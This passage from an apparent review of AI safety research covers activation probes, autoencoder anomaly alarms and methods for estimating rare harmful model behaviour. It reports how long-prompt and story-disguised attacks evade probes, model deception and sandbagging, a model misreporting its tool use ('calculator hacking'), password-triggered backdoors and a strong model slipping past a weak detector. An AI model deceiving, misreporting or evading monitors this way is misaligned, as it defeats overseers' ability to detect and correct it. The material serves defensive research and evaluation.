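| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Attention probe with rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
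| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The simplest probe averages its score over every token, so a short harmful request in a long prompt hardly affects the result. An attention probe gives some tokens more weight, but harmful tokens can still have little effect if the prompt is long enough. If each of ten harmful tokens gets 3,000 times the weight of an ordinary one, together they carry 97% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens but only 3% in a prompt of a million.

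Averaging scores over windows of ten tokens and using the highest average cut the share of long attacks missed from 87.9% to 3.0%, without any long training examples. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked slightly better but raised the training cost 22-fold.

Using the highest score makes false alarms more likely on long prompts, because each additional token is another chance for the probe to make a mistake. If a probe had an independent one-in-a-million chance of wrongly flagging each token, it would flag 63% of harmless prompts with a million tokens. One probe that used the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

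The overall error in the table is an average that weights false alarms on ordinary prompts much more heavily than missed attacks. The first attention probe had a lower overall error than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller language model, whose overall error was 3.71%. But the probe missed 88% of long attacks, while Flash Lite missed 55%. A developer who looked only at the overall error would have chosen the probe, even though it was worse at detecting long attacks.

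Other shifts remained difficult. The probe with rolling windows missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, even though its training data included such attacks. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story, not much better than the simplest probe's 48%.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either alone, although the estimates were uncertain, and it cost far less than checking every prompt with Flash. Google has since deployed probes based on this work. The success with long prompts depended on researchers knowing about the problem and having long attacks to test. They might have missed a shift that nobody had thought to test.

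### Choosing the directions for a probe

A probe can also fail when the information it needs is still in the activations. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B to detect deception in role-playing scenarios, then tested it on three other kinds of deception. They measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random deceptive answer higher than a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

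The probe scored 0.87 on one test about insider trading, 0.71 on another, and 0.61 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. Probes trained directly on the new cases, using only the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing data, scored between 0.87 and 0.95, so the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

Yoo and Skapars found that 8 to 15 well-chosen components were enough for a probe trained on role-playing to nearly match probes trained on the new cases. On the two harder tests, the same number of components with the most variance did much worse. But the researchers picked the well-chosen components using labeled examples of the new kinds of deception. When a language model instead chose components from descriptions of what they seemed to represent, the score rose from 0.71 to 0.88 on the harder insider trading test, but only from 0.61 to 0.66 on sandbagging.

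The deception probe did better without details that were specific to role-playing. Discarding detail usually hurt in the bracket experiment, because the network needed the fine distinctions to make its predictions.

### Learning from a handful of bad examples

Developers may have very few examples of the behavior they most want to detect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) give some reason for optimism in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They trained probes to detect spam email or dishonest answers, using one to ten positive examples and either an equal number of negative examples or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

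For the five best kinds of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the benefit almost disappeared. Examples of ordinary behavior are plentiful, so adding them is an easy way to improve a probe when examples of bad behavior are scarce. Adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but adding too many made the probes worse. Probes on larger models often needed fewer positive examples.

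These tests were narrow. Spam is a familiar concept for a language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success with spam doesn't guarantee success with new or complex misbehavior. When they tested the spam probes on text messages, the extra negatives slightly raised the AUROC but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false alarm rate.

Positive cases also made up half of the test set, far more than in a search for something rare. If one answer in 10,000 is dishonest, a probe that catches every dishonest answer at a 1% false alarm rate raises about 100 false alarms for each real case. Such a probe could select answers for closer inspection, but an alarm alone wouldn't be reliable evidence that a model was dishonest.

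### Using an autoencoder as an alarm

If an autoencoder describes familiar activations well, its failures might reveal unfamiliar inputs. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine two signs of trouble in an "energy score":

$$F=\frac{\lVert h-Dz\rVert^2}{s}+\sum_i z_i\log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the activations, divided by $s$, the median error on the training data. In the second term, $p_i$ is the share of training examples that activated feature $i$. A feature active in one example in 1,000 adds about 6.9 times its strength to the score, while a feature active in half of them adds nothing.

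Suresh and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories without typing errors and then added errors to its input. When every word contained an error, the model activated nearly 30% more features. With errors in half the words, the average energy score rose from 528 to 569. With errors in 20% of words, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so mild shifts are hard to detect in individual cases. Mild shifts can still matter, since errors in 5% of words reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of general knowledge from 66.7% to 51.0%.

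They also studied jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They picked the 100 features most correlated with a jailbreak's success. Successful jailbreaks activated an average of 10.2 of these features, and unsuccessful ones activated 5.3. Some difference is expected because they chose the features this way, but successful jailbreaks also activated more features overall. Training the model to make its features resemble those in failed jailbreaks reduced the success rate on new prompts from 46% to 7%, with almost no loss of general knowledge.

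An alarm of this kind doesn't need examples of the harm it is meant to catch, but it detects unfamiliarity rather than danger. A typing error can set it off despite usually being harmless, and a model could plan something harmful without setting it off by using features that are common in ordinary text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in how inputs relate to the correct labels. If only the second changes, the activations can look normal, so an alarm based on them can miss it.

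### Seeking bounds on the discarded detail

Greenspan and colleagues want to replace these tests with a guarantee. Their scale-aware interpretability agenda seeks descriptions for which the discarded detail provably has little effect. Let $X(h)$ be something we care about, such as the probability of a harmful action, and let $v$ be a change in the discarded part of the activations. The guarantee would be

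$$\lvert X(h+v)-X(h)\rvert\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every possible } v .$$

This is much stronger than a small average error. Suppose the discarded part $v$ usually has length 1, and each unit of length can change the probability of harm by up to 0.001. The effect is usually negligible, but if $v$ occasionally reaches length 200, the probability could change by 0.2. A guarantee therefore has to limit both how large $v$ can get and how strongly the network can respond to it.

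Greenspan and colleagues borrow two ideas from renormalization, the use of a cutoff and the ranking of variables by their effect at larger scales. They see something similar in autoencoders, where a small one may have a single feature for scientists in general and a larger one has separate features for Einstein and Turing. A good method would show when the finer features can safely be merged. They also note that a feature could be "dangerously irrelevant," shrinking as the description gets coarser while still affecting what the model does.

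The comparison with physics is incomplete because nobody knows the right measure of distance or scale inside a neural network. Particles interact mostly with their neighbors, which gives physicists a natural measure of scale, and they can often show that short-range details have limited effects at long range. Candidates for neural networks include the length of a passage of text and how much the activations vary along a given direction, but using variation could discard a rare and important feature, just as principal component analysis does.

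Greenspan and colleagues propose to build both a general tool for real networks and a toy model in which the theory can be worked out. Their 2026 paper only sketches them. They acknowledge that the tool may need too much compute to run on the largest models and that any guarantees may weaken outside idealized cases.

They also consider a probabilistic guarantee more achievable than a strict one. Such a guarantee could be useful, but like a low average error rate, it could still allow a failure in every dangerous case if those cases are rare enough. Until there is a proof, researchers can disturb the discarded directions and measure how much the model's behavior changes. But they can try only some disturbances, and random ones may miss the few that matter.

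## Estimating behavior too rare to appear in ordinary tests

The simplest way to measure how often a model does something harmful is to run it many times and count. This works for common behavior, but the most popular models answer billions of messages, so a failure too rare to show up in any test can still happen every day. Researchers have several ways to estimate how often such failures happen without waiting for them, and each depends on assumptions about how they arise.

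### What a clean test can show

Suppose a failure has probability $p$ and a tester sees none in $n$ independent trials. Setting the chance of this, $(1-p)^n$, to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ with 95% confidence:

$$p\le 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

A million trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in a million, which could still mean up to 3,000 failures in a billion messages.

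The limit assumes that the grader, the person or program that labels each output, detects every failure. If the grader detects only a fraction $c$ of them, the limit rises to $3/(cn)$. If it never detects a certain kind of harm, clean trials give no evidence about that harm.

The trials also have to resemble later use. Suppose a model always fails on a kind of request that makes up one in a million test messages. A million trials have a 37% chance of including no such request. If users later send such requests a thousand times as often, a billion messages will contain about a million failures.

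### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes Deployment Simulation, a way to make tests more like real use. Before releasing a model, OpenAI takes users' conversations with an earlier model, removes that model's answer and has the new model write its own. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as lying about the use of tools. OpenAI analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median forecast of how often a misbehavior would occur differed from the rate after release by a factor of 1.5.

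The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was much further off. It concerned "calculator hacking," in which a model uses a web browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments.

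For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and those are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

OpenAI states that the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million messages will occur about 100 times in a billion messages, but it has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. If it doesn't appear in the sample, the estimated rate is zero, and if it appears once, the estimate is ten times too high.

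The method also relies on the model's written reasoning to recognize some kinds of misbehavior, and that reasoning can be incomplete. Old conversations can't include requests that people will make only once a new model can handle them.

### Importance sampling

A tester can sample from a distribution in which failures are common and then correct for the change. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the real model gives answer $x$ to a certain request, and $q(x)$ the probability that an altered model gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

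$$\Pr(\text{harm})=\sum_x p(x)\,h(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The tester draws answers from the altered model and averages $h(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$. Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer one time in 10,000 and the altered model one time in ten, with the same ratio $p/q$ for every harmful answer. About 50 of 500 answers from the altered model will be harmful. Each counts as 1/1,000 of a case, so the estimate is 0.05 cases in 500, or 1 in 10,000. The same number of answers from the real model would have about a 5% chance of including a harmful one.

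Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made altered models by changing the activations of open models. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In the example above, the reduction would be about a thousandfold. Real reductions are smaller partly because the ratio $p/q$ varies between answers, so a few answers can dominate the average.

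They also used direct sampling to show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around safety training. In the table, the first column of results counts requests that got a harmful answer when the model always chose its most likely next token. The second counts requests that got at least one harmful answer in 10,000 random samples.

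| Model | One answer | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With so many samples, even rare false alarms by the grader add up. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B limits how common they can have been, because a rate of one in 50,000 would account for all of it. If the rate was the same for Llama-3.1-8B, about 68% of the requests would still have produced real harm.

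An estimate for one wording of a request is also a poor guide to other wordings. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings.

Importance sampling is correct on average, but its estimate can still be too low in almost every test. Suppose a model gives one kind of harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and another kind with probability 1 in 1,000. The altered model used for sampling gives the first kind often but the second only once in 100,000 answers. In 1,000 samples there is a 99% chance of seeing none of the second kind, which leaves an estimate of about 1 in 10,000, an eleventh of the true total. In the remaining 1% of tests, a single answer of the second kind raises the estimate to about 10%, which brings the average over many tests up to the correct value. A developer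 who runs one test will probably see the low estimate and have no reason to doubt it.

Mixing the original model into the altered one reduces this risk. To make harmful answers more common, the tester still needs some idea of what they look like.

### Splitting

Splitting breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. Let $r$ measure the severity of an outcome, and let $b_1<b_2<\dots<b_m$ be rising thresholds. Then

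$$\Pr(r\ge b_m)=\Pr(r\ge b_1)\prod_{j=2}^{m}\Pr(r\ge b_j\mid r\ge b_{j-1}).$$

A tester might run 1,000 cases and use the 100 most severe to set a first threshold. Small changes to those 100 produce 900 more cases above that threshold, and the 100 most severe of the combined 1,000 set the next one. Six stages, each with a probability of one in ten, reach an event with a probability of one in a million. This takes about 5,500 runs, while direct sampling would need a million runs to see the event once on average.

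Climate scientists have used splitting to simulate extreme heat waves in Europe. Finkel and O'Gorman explain that this works because an unusually hot season builds up gradually, so scientists can make slightly different copies of the simulations that are already hot. A sudden rainstorm ends before such copies can diverge, so Finkel and O'Gorman start the copies well before the event and reject those that don't reach the current threshold. In a toy model of the atmosphere, this method was about ten times as efficient as direct simulation.

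In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used splitting to estimate the probability that a model gives an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes a lot of computing power. They tested 12 models on random 40-token prompts. With one source of prompts, the estimated probability was about 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.3% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. Direct sampling agreed with splitting in the four cases where they compared the two, but they did not check much smaller probabilities this way.

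These probabilities depend heavily on the prompts. For Nemotron Nano 9B, generating the prompts from another model's tokens instead of its own lowered the estimate from 55% to 0.9%. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as comparisons on artificial prompts, not as rates users would experience.

Length is easy to measure, and a long answer passes through every shorter length, but many harms lack these properties. To study deception, for example, a grader would have to score the severity of each answer, and splitting would discard any case that the grader scored too low at an early stage.

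Some failures may have no milder form. If a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password, a nearly correct password produces an ordinary answer. Splitting then has no milder failures to guide its search, so it is no more likely than direct sampling to find the password. If the same harm can also arise gradually from another cause, splitting will probably find only that cause and give an estimate that looks complete but leaves out the password.

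### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Extreme value theory extrapolates from the largest observed values, whereas large deviation theory starts from a model of the process. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. A statistician can fit such a shape to the most extreme observations and use it to predict rarer ones.

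Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast risks in a large deployment from a small test. They first estimated, for each test request, the probability that the model's answer would show a certain harmful behavior. Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. Their method assumes that, for large $n$,

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k},$$

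and finds the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest requests. For example, suppose $Q(100)$ is 1 in 100 million and $Q(1{,}000)$ is 1 in a million. The formula then gives about 1 in 30,000 for $Q(10{,}000)$ and 1 in 2,400 for $Q(100{,}000)$.

They tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average (on a logarithmic scale).

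Jones and colleagues compared this with a simpler method that fits a normal curve to the scores of all the test requests, so the curve mainly reflects the ordinary ones. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time. In forecasting how common high-risk requests would be, it was off by an average factor of 2,000 to 11,000, compared with 6 or 7 for the method based on the ten riskiest requests.

Even a good fit to the most extreme observations can fail if the behavior changes beyond them. In one of Eshra and colleagues' experiments with Nemotron Nano 9B, a tenth of the answers were longer than 637 tokens and a hundredth were longer than 1,267, so the length roughly doubled each time the share fell tenfold. Extending this trend would predict that about one in a million answers reach 20,000 tokens. The estimated share was 0.93%, because answers that passed 1,267 tokens nearly always continued to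 the limit.

A separate cause that affects one request in a million would be even harder to predict, since it might not affect any of the ten riskiest of 1,000 requests. Jones and colleagues also assume that later requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, which may not hold if attackers adapt to the model. Sampling full answers took a lot of computation, so most of their forecasts covered only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword and left out other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate the probability of harm more directly.

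### Calculating the tail from a network's structure

All of these methods need examples of the failure or of something close to it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) proposes to estimate the probability of failure from the network itself, without finding an input that causes it.

Suppose a detector flags an action as catastrophic only if it scores very high on 20 features at once. If each feature is that high 1% of the time and they are independent, the probability is

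$$\left(\frac{1}{100}\right)^{20}=10^{-40}.$$

Sampling could never measure a probability this small, but it is easy to calculate if we assume the features are independent. The result depends heavily on that assumption, as mortgage ratings did before the financial crisis. If the features always rise together, the true probability is 1 in 100.

To extend the idea to a whole network, ARC considered starting with a probability distribution over inputs and approximating the distribution of activations at each layer in turn. One version describes each layer with features like those of a sparse autoencoder, chosen to minimize relative entropy. Relative entropy is an average, so it gives rare states little weight. ARC notes that a "lethality" feature might help predict catastrophe but be "almost useless for modeling behavior on typical inputs." Finding a measure that gives such features enough weight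 is one of the main open problems with the approach.

An estimator that works layer by layer also discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks whether the two results agree. They always agree, but if the function is too complicated for the estimator to analyze, the estimator treats the results as independent coin flips and puts the chance of agreement at 50%. ARC concluded that an estimator has to consider all the layers together.

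### Tests on small networks

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods for estimating the probability that a language model's top choice would be a particular token, given random inputs of various kinds. The models had one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

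The main structural method split each final activation into two parts and treated the parts as independent. Combining every first part with every second part turned 65,536 activations into about 4 billion artificial ones. This method did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in the structural approach because importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the rare output. They give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen number, so a search would estimate its probability as zero. But the outputs look random, so a good estimate is $2^{-256}$. Treating outputs as random would fail for a network that training had shaped to respond to a particular trigger, unless the estimator could detect the trigger's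 effect on the weights.

The ranking of the methods also depends on how one scores errors. If $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ the estimate, Wu and Hilton's score was

$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1 .$$

The penalty on this scale is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero has no finite score, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. A developer wouldn't have those probabilities in practice.

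Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how heavily to penalize underestimates. They also tried splitting on the model's activations instead of its input text. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, splitting on activations beat Wu and Hilton's structural method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When the score penalized underestimates much more, Wu and Hilton's method could do better because it tends to overestimate. Someone checking for catastrophic risks might reasonably prefer that bias, even though it leads to more false alarms.

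ARC has since had more success with simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied basic neural networks with random weights. Their method carries the mean and covariance of the activations forward through the network, along with higher-order quantities that measure how far their distribution departs from a normal one, without running any inputs. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, in some cases by a factor of over 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer.

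The networks in that study were untrained, and training creates the structure that matters for safety. *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes the goal of an algorithm that uses an explanation of a network to estimate how the network will behave. Progress toward this goal on trained networks is at an early stage. Current language models have billions of parameters, while ARC writes in *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained models, that merely matching the accuracy of random sampling on one with 432 parameters would be "a major research breakthrough."

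Even an accurate structural estimate would cover only the harms that the detector can recognize. ARC's default plan is to use a weaker, trusted AI system as the detector. If the weaker system has even a small chance of recognizing a catastrophic action, the estimate could reveal a dangerous model. If it has no chance, and the stronger model correctly predicts this, the stronger model could act catastrophically while its estimated risk stayed near zero.

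The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of inputs. For example, a model that predicts someone will solve a cryptographic puzzle after its release might misbehave only when an input contains the solution. Testers who can't solve the puzzle can't write that input. A distribution over all possible texts would include the solution, but with a probability so small that the estimate would reveal little about the actual risk. ARC hopes to build any information the model has about its future inputs into the estimate, but does not yet have a method.
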